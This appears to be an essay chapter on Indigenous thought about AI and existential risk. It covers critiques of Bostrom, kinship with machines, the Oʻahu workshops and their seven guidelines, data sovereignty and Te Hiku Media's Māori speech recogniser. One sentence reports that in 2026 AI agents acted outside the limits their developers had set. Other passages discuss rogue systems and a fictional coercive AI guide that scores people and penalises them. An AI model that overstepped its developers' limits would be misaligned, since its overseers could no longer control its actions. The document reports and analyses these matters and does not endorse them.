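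Whyte then considers how Anishinaabe ancestors who lived when the United States was new would see the present. They governed themselves through a seasonal round, in which authority passed between clans, bands, villages and other groups over the year. Today they would find their descendants less healthy and less wealthy than their neighbours, with little power over their own environment and their history barely mentioned in state schools. Whyte thinks they would see this as a dystopia, mainly because their people's ability to act together has shrunk so much. His argument is about self-rule as well as suffering, so higher incomes would not answer it.

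Whyte calls this exercise "counterfactual dialogue". People ask what their ancestors and descendants would think of the present, and what each would advise. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and Whyte uses it to explain why someone might feel that she lives alongside both. His participants consult their ancestors as well as their descendants, whereas the students in the Kochi experiment spoke only for future generations.

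The Menominee of the Great Lakes may have reasoned in this way. They once lived across 10 million acres, but the United States confined them to a reservation about a fiftieth of that size. In 1856 they designed a timber business that could survive on the smaller area, and their forest still has abundant plants and animals. Whyte suggests that this generation foresaw that its descendants would want the forest for spiritual and cultural reasons as well as for income.

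A weakness of counterfactual dialogue is that a community could use it to confirm what it already believes. The ancestors in Whyte's example object to the same things that trouble him: the loss of women's authority, mistrust between nations, and indifference to other living beings. He admits that real ancestors had many flaws and that the sources are limited and often biased. His claim is about what their way of life would have required if it had flourished fully, which makes the dialogue useful for examining one's values.

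### Whose world is ending

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, criticize the large popular literature on human extinction, global catastrophe and ecological collapse. Much of it, written by scientists, political scientists and journalists, claims to protect the future of "humanity". Mitchell and Chaudhury ask whose world these writers expect to end. They argue that the genre's assumptions reveal an effort to secure "white futures" rather than a general concern with the future, and they find fairer and livelier alternatives in Black, Indigenous and other futurisms. *The End of the World, for Whom?* makes a similar complaint. Its author, who works in the climate justice movement, writes that the world others fear losing is "not a world that we have ever had full access to".

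The claim about motives is hard to establish. A scientist who warns of an engineered pandemic may sincerely want to protect everyone, and a successful vaccine would save people of every colour. The criticism is more convincing as a claim about what these writers leave out. If a disaster destroyed most poor countries, but a few rich ones recovered and eventually settled the galaxy, a longtermist's total of future lives might be nearly as large as before. Someone who asked only whether humanity survived would overlook the disappearance of hundreds of peoples.

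### What Bostrom wrote about genocide

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, accuses Bostrom himself of a colonialist attitude that "downplays the history of genocides and Indigenous suffering". Its evidence comes largely from his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, which classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living as they would like. Only a global, terminal risk is existential. Bostrom's example of a local terminal risk is genocide, which he says "happened to several Indian nations".

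The charge is therefore partly wrong. The chapter suggests that Bostrom considers such violence endurable, but he puts genocide in his most severe class of harm. The words the chapter quotes about humanity's eventual recovery come from a sentence about conventional world wars and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. Bostrom calls these "extremely horrible events" and adds that they could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. He also says that an endurable risk may still be serious and unacceptable.

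Another passage from Bostrom better supports the chapter's argument. He lists disasters that have happened many times, including earthquakes, both world wars, smallpox and AIDS, and calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He doesn't name genocide here, but the Second World War included the Holocaust, and smallpox helped to destroy Indigenous societies in the Americas. He acknowledges that such events are tragic for those immediately affected, but asserts that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or determined the long-term fate of the species.

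Disease and conquest changed which peoples live in the Americas, which languages they speak and which governments rule them. Whyte cites an estimate, from Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, that colonisation killed 50 million Indigenous people there. A longtermist has as much reason as anyone to ask how long the effects of such an event will last.

*Endgame Philosophy* finds the same attitude in a graph of world population that Bostrom published in 2013. He writes in the caption that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". This is true, but the graph would also look the same if a people of 10,000 had vanished, because births elsewhere would soon restore the total even though that people would still be gone.

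The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk, because its perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human and so permanently limit what humanity can become. However, perpetrators do not always succeed, and even a completed genocide may leave most of humanity's possible futures open. If every genocide were an existential catastrophe, the term could no longer single out the disaster that nobody survives.

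### Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild

The hope in these Indigenous accounts depends on survivors. French can learn from Miigwan because some of their people escaped the Recruiters, and only living descendants can imagine what Whyte's ancestors would say. On a University of Oxford podcast, a Diné and Apache researcher repeats a teaching from her ancestors that "we have always been here and we will always be here". Human extinction would make the second half of that teaching false for every people, and nobody would be left to replant a forest, revive a language or demand justice.

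In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster that killed 99 per cent would leave 80 million survivors. A disaster that killed everyone would cause only 80 million more deaths, but it would also end every family, nation and tradition and prevent all later generations. Parfit made a similar comparison in 1984 and thought the loss of the last 1 per cent mattered more than the loss of the other 99. People who reject his ranking can still agree that extinction is a different kind of loss, and someone who believes in relational duties would.

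The record of survival is also skewed, because only peoples who survived conquest can describe how they did it. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the activist Winona LaDuke as saying that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. The figure depends on what counts as a nation, but even a much lower one would show that survival is not guaranteed. Survivors have also needed somewhere to go, as when some Anishinaabe communities found asylum with other Anishinaabe on the Canadian side of the border. People could not escape this way from an AI system that controlled the whole planet.

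This reply refutes the inference that extinction matters less because some peoples have survived an apocalypse, but Whyte never draws that inference. He objects to stories that present the climate crisis as the first great disaster, because they hide the earlier ones and those who caused them. He also warns against would-be rescuers. In the nineteenth century, the "friends of the Indian" thought it their high moral duty to support policies that broke up Indigenous territories into private property. Indigenous peoples therefore have good reason to question anyone who offers to save humanity on their behalf, whether or not the danger is real.

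### Whether existential risk can include the loss of a people

These writers use a people's "world" to mean roughly the land, language, institutions and relationships through which its members live as that people. Such a world can end while most of them stay alive. The table compares this loss with others, using Bostrom's 2002 categories.

| Loss | Who remains | What they could restore | Bostrom's category |
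|---|---|---|---|
| A people loses its land and self-rule | Many of its members | Often some land, language and authority | Local; terminal only if the damage is irreversible |
| A people is annihilated | Other peoples | Records and objects at most | Local and terminal |
| One power permanently suppresses every other way of life | Most of humanity | Nothing, as long as that power lasts | Existential, if it drastically limits humanity's potential |
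| Humanity goes extinct | Nobody | Nothing | Existential |

Bostrom's definition already includes some losses of culture and self-rule, provided they are worldwide and permanent. If a government used AI to permanently impose one language and one way of life on everyone, humanity would survive with only a small part of its possible future. Bostrom calls a future that achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable a "shriek", though he applies the term to beings who have advanced beyond present humans. Cremer and Kemp point out that much depends on who decides which futures are desirable.

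The loss of a single people does not count as an existential risk unless humanity's potential depended heavily on that people. Widening the definition to include it would probably be a mistake. The Potawatomi removal and the death of everyone on Earth call for different kinds of prevention, and only the removal leaves people who can claim redress. It seems better to reserve "existential risk" for humanity as a whole and to recognise the permanent destruction of a people's world as another grave harm. Officials should then have to consider that harm separately, so that they cannot treat a policy as harmless merely because the species would survive.

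Longtermists have their own reason to care about this harm. Greaves and MacAskill look for persistent states, and a language that dies unrecorded stays lost for as long as humanity exists. Peoples have already lost languages, whereas an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is still hypothetical. But if only total welfare counts, another population of the same size and happiness could replace a vanished people without making the world worse. Anyone who values a people's language or self-government for its own sake will reject that conclusion, and redefining existential risk would not resolve the disagreement.

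### Apocalypse from below and from above

Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, takes a position between those who warn of the end of the world and those who distrust all such warnings. He accepts that the warnings are dangerous, because people who believe that history is heading for catastrophe may stop debating and may tolerate surveillance or violence to prevent it. But he does not want to abandon the idea of apocalypse, and he borrows a method from just war theory. Just as philosophers judge a war by its cause, conduct and aims, he judges an apocalyptic movement by who starts it and why, how it makes its case, and what it hopes to achieve.

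Davidson is most concerned with who gives the warning. An apocalypse "from below" is imagined by oppressed people, who have little hope of change through ordinary politics. By imagining the end of the present order, they can see how thoroughly it excludes them and what might replace it. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a Black man in New York can eat at a once-segregated hotel only after a comet has destroyed the city. For such groups the catastrophe may already have happened, so a story about the future can describe the present.

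Apocalyptic talk "from above" comes from people who already have the power to change things. Davidson argues that they hide their own choices when they talk of doom. Colonisers in the Americas made the dispossession of Indigenous peoples look unavoidable when they had chosen it. His recent examples include Silicon Valley billionaires who claim that dangers such as nuclear war or misaligned AI can be survived only by escaping to bunkers or space colonies. A billionaire who can pay for a space colony could presumably also fund AI safety work or campaign for laws to restrain AI.

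The test is limited because a speaker's social position does not show whether a warning is true. An astronomer in a wealthy country who discovers an approaching asteroid should still report it. It can also be hard to tell whether a movement represents the oppressed. Davidson notes that the Nazis borrowed the apocalyptic language of medieval peasants and claimed to speak for the oppressed. He answers that one must look at who actually holds power, which is sound advice but leaves room for dispute.

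He also gives longtermists more support than his two labels suggest. He accepts that a case can be made for movements that aim to prevent nuclear war. He discusses the political theorist Alison McQueen, who defends imagining a catastrophe in order to avoid it, because people tend to underestimate global risks. A warning about AI could meet most of his conditions on conduct if those who gave it admitted their uncertainty and left open how to respond. It would meet fewer if a company used it to present its own plan as the only option.

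The distinction between above and below works less well when the two groups need each other. A researcher at a wealthy AI company may be the first to notice that a system is dangerous, and a Menominee or Anishinaabe community cannot inspect that system itself. The community has good reason to want the warning, but much less reason to let the company decide how to respond.

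## Indigenous thinkers on AI, from kinship with machines to a research programme

Indigenous people can also decide for themselves how to respond to AI. A small group of artists, scholars and engineers has worked on this since about 2017, mostly in Canada, Hawaiʻi, Australia and New Zealand. They began by asking whether a machine could be a relative and, if so, what people would owe it, questions that regulators rarely ask.

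### Land, relatives and stones

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) was a reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab. Ito criticised people who think computers will eventually simulate the whole world, and he approved of efforts to design AI around human well-being. Lewis and colleagues shared his criticism but thought he still put human beings at the centre. They wanted people to treat AI systems as non-human relatives, with mutual respect, rather than as tools or slaves. Three of the four authors each wrote a part from their own tradition, and all four said they did not speak for their communities.

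The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista puns on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, by writing it "ʻĀIna" to suggest that people should treat AI as they would treat whatever feeds them. In the story she tells, a child named Hāloa was stillborn, and taro, the staple food of Hawaiians, grew from his buried body. Taro is therefore a relative to Hawaiians, who still avoid arguing when *poi*, or pounded taro, is on the table.

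Arista judges a relationship by whether it is *pono* (correct, balanced and good for those in it). Traditional Hawaiian government also sought pono, and its leaders considered the health of later generations as well as their own. By this standard she finds present AI badly out of balance, because people imagine it as a slave that adds to the wealth and *mana*, or power, of its developers. The comparison with land is more useful for criticising AI than for describing it, because land fed Hawaiians though nobody designed it to, whereas people build an AI system for a purpose, which may be to take from Hawaiians.

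Early in 2018, Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, suggested that AI could be included in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. The Plains Cree language sorts everything into animate and inanimate, and everything in either category has a place in the circle. The categories are flexible. Some toys are inanimate until a child plays with them, and a record player is animate although a radio is not. Pechawis made the suggestion at a dinner party he and his wife gave, mostly for Native friends from several nations. Most of the guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI had already advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology", which was a reason for caution about making it kin.

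Pechawis also telephoned Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, who immediately explained how a Cree speaker would address an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, my younger brother or sister. When Pechawis asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle, he thought about it and said yes, but added that he would not treat a baby giraffe the same way as his baby grandchild. Goulet expected many Cree people to refuse outright, and Pechawis agreed.

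Goulet's proviso matters for AI safety because, if kinship required equal treatment, engineers who confine, test or switch off an AI system might be mistreating a relative. The giraffe example suggests that people can care for a being and still keep it out of the house.

The guests' objection is harder to answer. A family can decide how to treat a giraffe, but a company decides what its AI system does, and the company would remain the strongest party in any relationship with that system. Someone who calls the system a sister may give it trust that the company has not earned. Pechawis calls his guests' fears well grounded but still believes that Cree understanding makes the machines kin and that people should base the relationship on love.

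Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, considers people's relationships with machines without debating which machines are intelligent enough to deserve one. In the Lakota teachings she draws on, stones are ancestors that see, know and speak, and spirits come from a powerful being outside humanity. An engineer therefore could not create a spirit, but a machine might already contain one, a question Kite leaves open. She points out that computers are made partly of minerals, so anyone who has a relationship with AI also has one with the mines. Readers who doubt that stones have spirits can still accept this point, since people who live near a mine bear some of the harm from making computers they may never use.

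### What Pechawis fears, and what he doesn't

In his part of the essay, Pechawis also says he fears anonymous hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations. They would carry out social, economic and military strategies based on the values that have fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples and brought everyone to the edge of environmental collapse. He thinks they would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and even less public accountability. "I am not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity," he writes, referring to the computer system that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films.

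Pechawis is describing a catastrophe that more powerful machines might cause in the future, so he can't be counted among those who care only about the harm AI does now. His forecast also has precedents, because governments have used many institutions against Indigenous peoples, including the residential schools. In 2018, by contrast, nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped its makers and done great harm.

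Longtermists have a similar fear. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, describe a dictator whose AI system preserves his goals indefinitely. Lewis and colleagues also expect early choices to persist, but they claim only that present assumptions about AI will shape the future "for decades hence".

Pechawis sets aside the possibility that a system will pursue aims nobody wanted it to have. He gives no argument against it and says only that it doesn't worry him. This danger and the one that does worry him call for different work. If engineers learned to make every system obey its owner perfectly, they would remove the danger of a rogue machine but barely reduce the other, because the owner could still be a government that wanted Indigenous land. Even a just government could lose control of a system it did not understand.

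In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some developers paused training. These events bear on the danger he set aside, but they do not refute him, because none of them amounted to an attempt to destroy humanity. They do make it harder to assume that powerful systems will do what companies and governments want, and his own fear partly depends on that assumption.

Pechawis suggests as one remedy that Cree programmers could write programming languages based on Cree thought. But he notes that Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of the United States population, so they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He therefore hopes that self-aware systems built by other people might become curious, learn Cree and take part in Cree cultural life, perhaps even in sacred ceremonies.

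If a system could adopt Cree values in this way, its makers would not have fixed its values for good. It might also adopt worse values or develop its own, which brings back the risk of a rogue machine. Pechawis also admits that many advanced systems would never have contact with the general public. Systems that direct weapons are probably both the most in need of new values and the least likely to have that contact.

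### The Oʻahu workshops and seven guidelines

The essay helped inspire two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu in 2019, on 1–2 March and from 26 May to 2 June. The thirty-five people who accepted invitations came from Hawaiian, Māori, Cree, Lakota, Cherokee, Coquille, Basque, Aboriginal Australian and other communities, and included engineers, artists, linguists and keepers of cultural knowledge. The organisers invited a few non-Indigenous collaborators but wanted an Indigenous majority, because Indigenous voices can be overlooked in global policy discussions. Most of the money came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

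On the first morning, participants discussed how to protect cultural knowledge. They agreed to keep the recordings to themselves and to review the resulting paper before publication. In the afternoon, they pictured a gathering of their community 50 to 100 years ahead and asked what object or being would connect it with AI.

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) collects 14 contributions, including essays, poems and an account of a software prototype. In the title, "protocol" means the rules of conduct for starting, keeping and changing a relationship, though engineers also use the word for the rules by which computers exchange data.

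The contributors hoped to find a role for AI between the slave of *Blade Runner* and the tyrant of *Terminator*. Scott Benesiinaabandan, an Anishinaabe artist, suggests modelling AI on the helper at an Anishinaabe ceremony, and thinks such an AI could teach endangered languages or watch over Indigenous territory from drones. Michelle Lee Brown, who is Basque, sketches an AI in the form of an eel that would teach people to care for real eels. But Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist, warns that AI could continue the colonial exploitation of Indigenous peoples. The workshop notes also record a worry that elders might end up talking only to machines.

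The paper opens with seven guidelines for anyone who develops AI with Indigenous communities:

1. **Locality:** Designers should work with a specific community, so that the system helps to care for that community while connecting it to the wider world.
2. **Relationality and reciprocity:** Systems should take account of how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and each community should decide what place AI has among its relations.
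3. **Responsibility, relevance and accountability:** A system that people develop by, with or for an Indigenous community should answer to that community first.
4. **Governance from Indigenous protocols:** Rules about the use, role and rights of AI should grow out of the protocols that communities already have.
5. **The cultural nature of computing:** Designers should recognise their own cultural assumptions and make room for other people's.
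6. **Ethics for the whole "stack":** Designers should aim to do no harm at any stage, from the extraction of materials to their return to the earth.
7. **Data sovereignty:** Indigenous communities should control how others collect, analyse and use their data.

The working group calls this a first version and does not rank the guidelines, so it is unclear which should prevail when they conflict, for example if one community wants a system that needs minerals from a mine another community opposes. The guidelines also suit a project with a known community better than a general-purpose system with millions of users around the world, whose developers could hardly form a partnership with every people it affects.

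None of the seven deals with a system that resists its operators. The workshop notes do list "AI safety", but the entry beside it is "Responsibility to put things back". A longtermist would find that definition much too narrow, but it covers damage to land and water, which longtermist accounts of AI safety usually leave out.

### Kite's computer, from mine to disposal

In her contribution to the paper, Kite works out what an ethical computer would require. She wrote it in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and Benesiinaabandan. The Lakota expression for doing something ethically is doing it "in a Good Way." Her model is the sweat lodge, a structure of willow poles in which people pray and purify themselves in steam from hot stones.

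Before building a lodge, a person serves as a Fire Keeper for someone else and assists others until a vision calls him to start his own practice. Kite's computer builders would likewise begin by consulting people who understand computing, ethics and mining. They would then have to explain why anyone needs the device. If they had a good answer, they would identify everyone the device affected, including the people who live near the mines, the workers who transport and assemble the parts, the eventual users, and the land and minerals themselves.

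Next, the builders would obtain the materials. A Lakota person who cuts willows for a lodge offers tobacco in return, and Stover says that builders must sometimes look elsewhere to avoid destroying "an entire family of willows". For a computer, Kite asks for fair wages, the repair of damaged land, and research into devices that need no newly mined material.

The builders would then arrange the circuits to have symbolic meaning as well as a function, and offer tobacco at each step. They would prepare the processor and memory with the care that a Fire Keeper gives to the fire. Once the computer worked, they would name it and announce it to everyone on their list, explaining clearly what they had built and why. They would have to design the machine so that people could repair it and eventually reuse its parts, and they would remain responsible for its effects even after it stopped working.

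This covers only the hardware. Kite proposes eight "streams" of protocol for a complete AI system, including others for data, software and oversight.

She holds that nobody can make AI ethically until its physical parts are made ethically, a standard that would probably rule out every large system in use. She admits that some of her ideas are not yet possible and that others would require radical changes in how technology companies work. The paper describes a procedure rather than a finished machine. A government could still require fair wages, land repair and repairable devices without adopting any Lakota ceremony. The question about need would be harder to impose, because companies rarely let outsiders decide whether a product should exist.

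Kite also says that the protocols plan for "Seven Generations of AI". Stover gives the more familiar version, in which the earth must still be able to provide for people seven generations from now. If a generation of AI lasts two years, seven last only 14 years, far less than seven human generations. Kite's concern with mines and waste fits the longer period much better.

### A week's prototype and the guide called Kuanoʻo

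At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team took about a week to build Hua Kiʻi, an app that gives the Hawaiian name for an object the user photographs. The team used an existing image recogniser that could identify up to 90 kinds of object, took translations from an online dictionary, and relied on Hawaiian speakers to fill the gaps and correct mistakes. The speakers found no Hawaiian word for "ski" and could not agree on one for "backpack".

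The recogniser worked for objects familiar in Western countries, such as fire hydrants. The team lacked the many pictures needed to train it on objects that matter in Hawaiian culture. The developers describe the result as an English app with "a veneer of Hawaiian". They also hoped to offer other languages based on the user's location, but had time to complete only Hawaiian.

Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer on the team, wrote a short story about what such an app might become. A retired American who served in Hawaiʻi with the US Army returns as a tourist. The islands are independent again, and every visitor must wear a headset. The headset charges him 0.001 of a unit of cryptocurrency for every five seconds of English he speaks in public. An AI guide named Kuanoʻo checks his driving record, sees that his "friendliness" score is only 3.4 and doubles the charge. He insults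 her, and his score falls to 3.32. If it falls below 3.3, he will face deportation and a fine.

At the doubled rate, the charges are:

One minute of English in public: 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 units
One day's entry to a "free speech zone": 0.05 units

A day in the zone therefore costs about as much as two minutes of talking outside it. The tourist can complain by telephone, but he must pay for the call and the operators speak Hawaiian. The headset also tracks his brain activity during a compulsory history lesson. Kuanoʻo boasts that she has interrupted the lesson for five years without a complaint, and an older program replies that people don't complain because they are scared of her.

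The story is funny, partly because a former soldier of the country that annexed Hawaiʻi now has to follow Hawaiian rules. A people with an endangered language has good reason to protect it. But Kuanoʻo is a powerful system that works for a government, scores people on their behaviour and makes her decisions hard to challenge. Pechawis feared systems like this when they served the values of colonial states, and Kuanoʻo shows that they could also be dangerous when serving Indigenous values.

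She would do quite well on several of the seven guidelines, since she supports a local language, teaches the history of the islands and serves Hawaiians first. Apart from the general instruction to do no harm, the guidelines do little to protect the tourist, and they would do little more for a Hawaiian who spoke mainly English and disagreed with the government.

It would be unfair to read a comic story as a policy proposal, but Running Wolf follows it with a short essay on the technical steps towards Kuanoʻo, and he ends by calling her "within reach". The essay focuses on speech and image recognition for languages with few resources, and does not discuss the penalties or the scores. An independent Hawaiʻi could have those tools without the punishments, but its people would need some way to inspect the system and overrule it.

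### The Abundant Intelligences programme

According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, the workshops led to a larger research programme called Abundant Intelligences. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) sets out its aims and methods. The programme has Canadian public funding through a Partnership Grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council and the Transformation stream of the New Frontiers in Research Fund. The research team comes from 16 Indigenous communities in New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and Africa.

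The programme aims to adapt existing computing methods to Indigenous knowledge systems, develop new methods that help Indigenous communities, and make AI in general more humane. Lewis and colleagues think AI's main problem is epistemological, in that its builders have too narrow an idea of knowledge and intelligence. They criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's widely cited definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition treats intelligence as a property of a single agent, but Lewis and colleagues argue that culture and relationships determine which actions count as intelligent.

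They also object to the definition's history. Legg and Hutter drew on a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in 1994, which included claims about differences in IQ between racial groups. She sent it to 131 researchers, and 52 signed. This history is a good reason to distrust attempts to rank peoples by intelligence, but a definition with a bad source can still be useful. The ability that Legg and Hutter describe also matters for safety, whether or not we call it intelligence, because a system that can achieve its goals almost anywhere may be dangerous even if it lacks all the relational qualities that Lewis and colleagues value. Their criticism is stronger when engineers are deciding what a system should be for.

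Most of the research is done by local groups called Pods, each based at an Indigenous-centred laboratory. There were four in 2024, and organisers hoped for at least six. The Hawaiian Pod combines traditional farming knowledge with soil science to build software for making decisions about land. The Canadian Pod is looking for ways to include Haudenosaunee and Blackfoot stories in how AI systems represent the world. The New Zealand Pod applies AI tools based on a Māori worldview to Māori data, and the Pod at Bard College in New York State explores Lakota art and dreams.

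The Pods follow a method with six overlapping phases:

1. **Understand:** Researchers listen to a community and build trust.
2. **Imagine:** They work with the community to picture what AI could do for it.
3. **Formalise:** They put the relevant knowledge into a form that a computer can process.
4. **Develop:** They create the datasets, models and algorithms.
5. **Implement:** They test prototypes and revise them in response to the community's criticism.
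6. **Integrate:** The community makes the technology part of its own practices.

Formalising looks like the hardest phase. Lewis and colleagues say that much Indigenous knowledge exists in stories, songs and dances, and that it keeps the complexity of experience, whereas Western science looks for simple general principles. A database could record that Siletz people used flying ants to know when to hunt eels, but it could not bring the people together for the harvest, which is what Whyte valued. Lewis and colleagues accept that the gap between the two kinds of knowledge may be too wide to bridge, but they think the experiment would be worthwhile even if it only showed that.

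They also answer people who would rather avoid AI, arguing that existing elites will keep control of it if Indigenous people refuse to engage. This is a reasonable argument for some involvement, but a community might have more influence by refusing a bad project than by helping to design it. Some Indigenous organisations still advise resistance. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI reflections resources from Indigenous scholars artists activists* (2025), a university reading list, includes a guide to "Understanding and Resisting Generative AI" by Animikii, an Indigenous technology company.

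Lewis and colleagues describe the programme's prototypes as anticipated outcomes, so their paper cannot show whether the method works. A more recent example of formalising comes from Carleton University in Ottawa, which hosts none of the four Pods. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches academic literature for Indigenous knowledge and organises it under nine headings developed with Inuit partners. The researchers designed the output so that experts and communities could check it later. The software can find only what scholars have written down, so it would miss much of the knowledge that Lewis and colleagues consider most important.

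The table separates what each project had produced from what its authors still proposed at the time they wrote.

| Project | What existed | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Kiʻi (2019) | A working prototype that named up to 90 kinds of object in Hawaiian | More languages, and recognition of culturally important objects |
| Kite's hardware protocol (2020) | A written procedure | A computer built by that procedure |
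| Kuanoʻo (2020) | A short story and a list of technical steps | The AI guide |
| Abundant Intelligences (2024) | Grants, a team, four Pods and a research method | Prototypes that communities had tested and adopted |
| Carleton's search software (2026) | Nine headings and a working method of identifying knowledge | Validation by experts and communities |

The Hawaiian Pod's soil software would probably be the easiest to test. Researchers could give it to some farmers and ordinary agricultural software to others, then compare the condition of the land after several seasons. They would also have to ask the farmers whether the software had changed how they cared for the land, because soil measurements would not show whether the farmers' relationship with it had improved. Before any of this, the people whose knowledge went into the software would have to agree to its use and be able to withdraw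 it.

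## Indigenous authority over data, models and data centres

A community can withdraw its knowledge from a research project only if it has some power over the researchers. A sympathetic university may grant that power, but an AI company or a provincial government often has reasons not to. Since about 2019, Indigenous peoples have sought this power through international standards, licences for their own data and, more recently, lawsuits over data centres.

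### Free, prior and informed consent

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The Declaration is not a treaty, so its force in any country depends largely on that country's laws and courts.

Consent is free if nobody has applied pressure, prior if it comes before the decision, and informed if the people concerned know what they are agreeing to. The Declaration requires it more strictly in some situations than in others. Article 10 forbids states to relocate a people without its consent, and Article 29 requires them to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on its land without it. Article 19 is weaker, requiring states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures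 that may affect Indigenous peoples. Article 32 has similar wording for projects that affect their land, water or other resources. A law on AI would usually fall under Article 19 and a data centre under Article 32.

Governments and Indigenous advocates disagree about what should happen when a people refuses consent. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it interpreted the consent articles as calling for meaningful consultation, but not necessarily agreement. Many advocates answer that consent is meaningless if a people cannot withhold it. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009. He denied that Indigenous peoples have a general veto, but thought that the more seriously a project would affect a people, the stronger the presumption against going ahead without its consent.

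Anaya's reading seems to fit the text best. The drafters prohibited forced relocation outright, so they presumably chose the softer wording of Article 32 deliberately. But a government that approves a project and consults afterwards has not tried to obtain consent in advance, so it breaches Article 32 even if there is no veto.

The Declaration also covers culture. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), an article by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes Article 31, which gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literatures, and the intellectual property in them. Under Article 11, states owe redress when others take such property without consent. Neither provision mentions AI. A recording of an elder's story is clearly part of an oral tradition, but it is less clear whether a people can claim the numerical settings a model has learned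 from thousands of recordings.

### The CARE Principles

The last of the seven guidelines from the Oʻahu workshops calls for Indigenous data sovereignty, a right that covers data about a people's lands as well as its members. According to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Māori understand this right to mean that anyone who uses Māori data should follow Māori law and standards rather than those of the colonial government.

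The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE Principles in 2019. They complement the older FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes it easier for strangers to use data, while CARE is about who benefits from that use and who decides on it:

1. **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example through better services or stronger self-government.
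2. **Authority to control:** They should govern the data and decide how it represents them.
3. **Responsibility:** People who work with the data should show how their work supports self-determination.
4. **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should come first at every stage, including any future use.

The CARE principles go further than the individual consent a university normally asks for. A woman can agree to let researchers record her voice, but a model trained on it might imitate a dialect that belongs to her whole community. CARE gives the community a say too, but it does not specify who speaks for the community or what should happen if she and its leaders disagree. The principles are voluntary unless a funder, law or contract makes them binding.

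### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media has tried to give similar ideas some legal force. It began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five local tribes. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and defined its purpose as passing on a living language from one generation to the next. By then the station had recorded fluent speakers for more than twenty years. It put its archive online because 84 per cent of the tribes' members lived outside the region. Transcribing thousands of hours by hand was very slow. In 2018, Te Hiku won public funding to teach computers *te reo*, the Māori language.

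A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the words spoken. Te Hiku first asked elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud, but this produced too few recordings. Its staff then contacted every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the one that submitted the most. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that Te Hiku collected 310 hours in ten days, and that one educator recorded 4,000 phrases. More than 2,500 people signed up, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku promised contributors that it would look after the recordings, but told them "you still own your audio".

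*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written from inside Te Hiku, reports that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, while the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. This rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku measured its error rate on sentences that its own staff had chosen and labelled, so the figures are better evidence of its progress than of its lead over other systems.

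A lower error rate was not always enough for Te Hiku to release a model. An earlier version tended to lose text when a second person began to speak. The engineers trained a new version that handled this better and made fewer errors overall, but the language specialists noticed that it no longer transcribed the local accent well. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h". When they said *whakamua*, or "forward", the new model sometimes wrote "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense.

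The team was willing to tolerate the second fault for a while, because either word could be grammatical, but it would not release a model that failed on the speech of the five tribes the team answers to. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write "h" for every h sound. They added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the accent problem, and the overall error rate fell again.

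A developer who cared only about the average would probably have released the faulty version. Te Hiku instead set a condition that no improvement in the average could outweigh, much as Loi and colleagues think that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh a basic right. Meeting the condition did not reduce accuracy in this case. The case would have been a harder test of Te Hiku's commitment if the team could have served the local accent only by making the model worse for most other Māori speakers.

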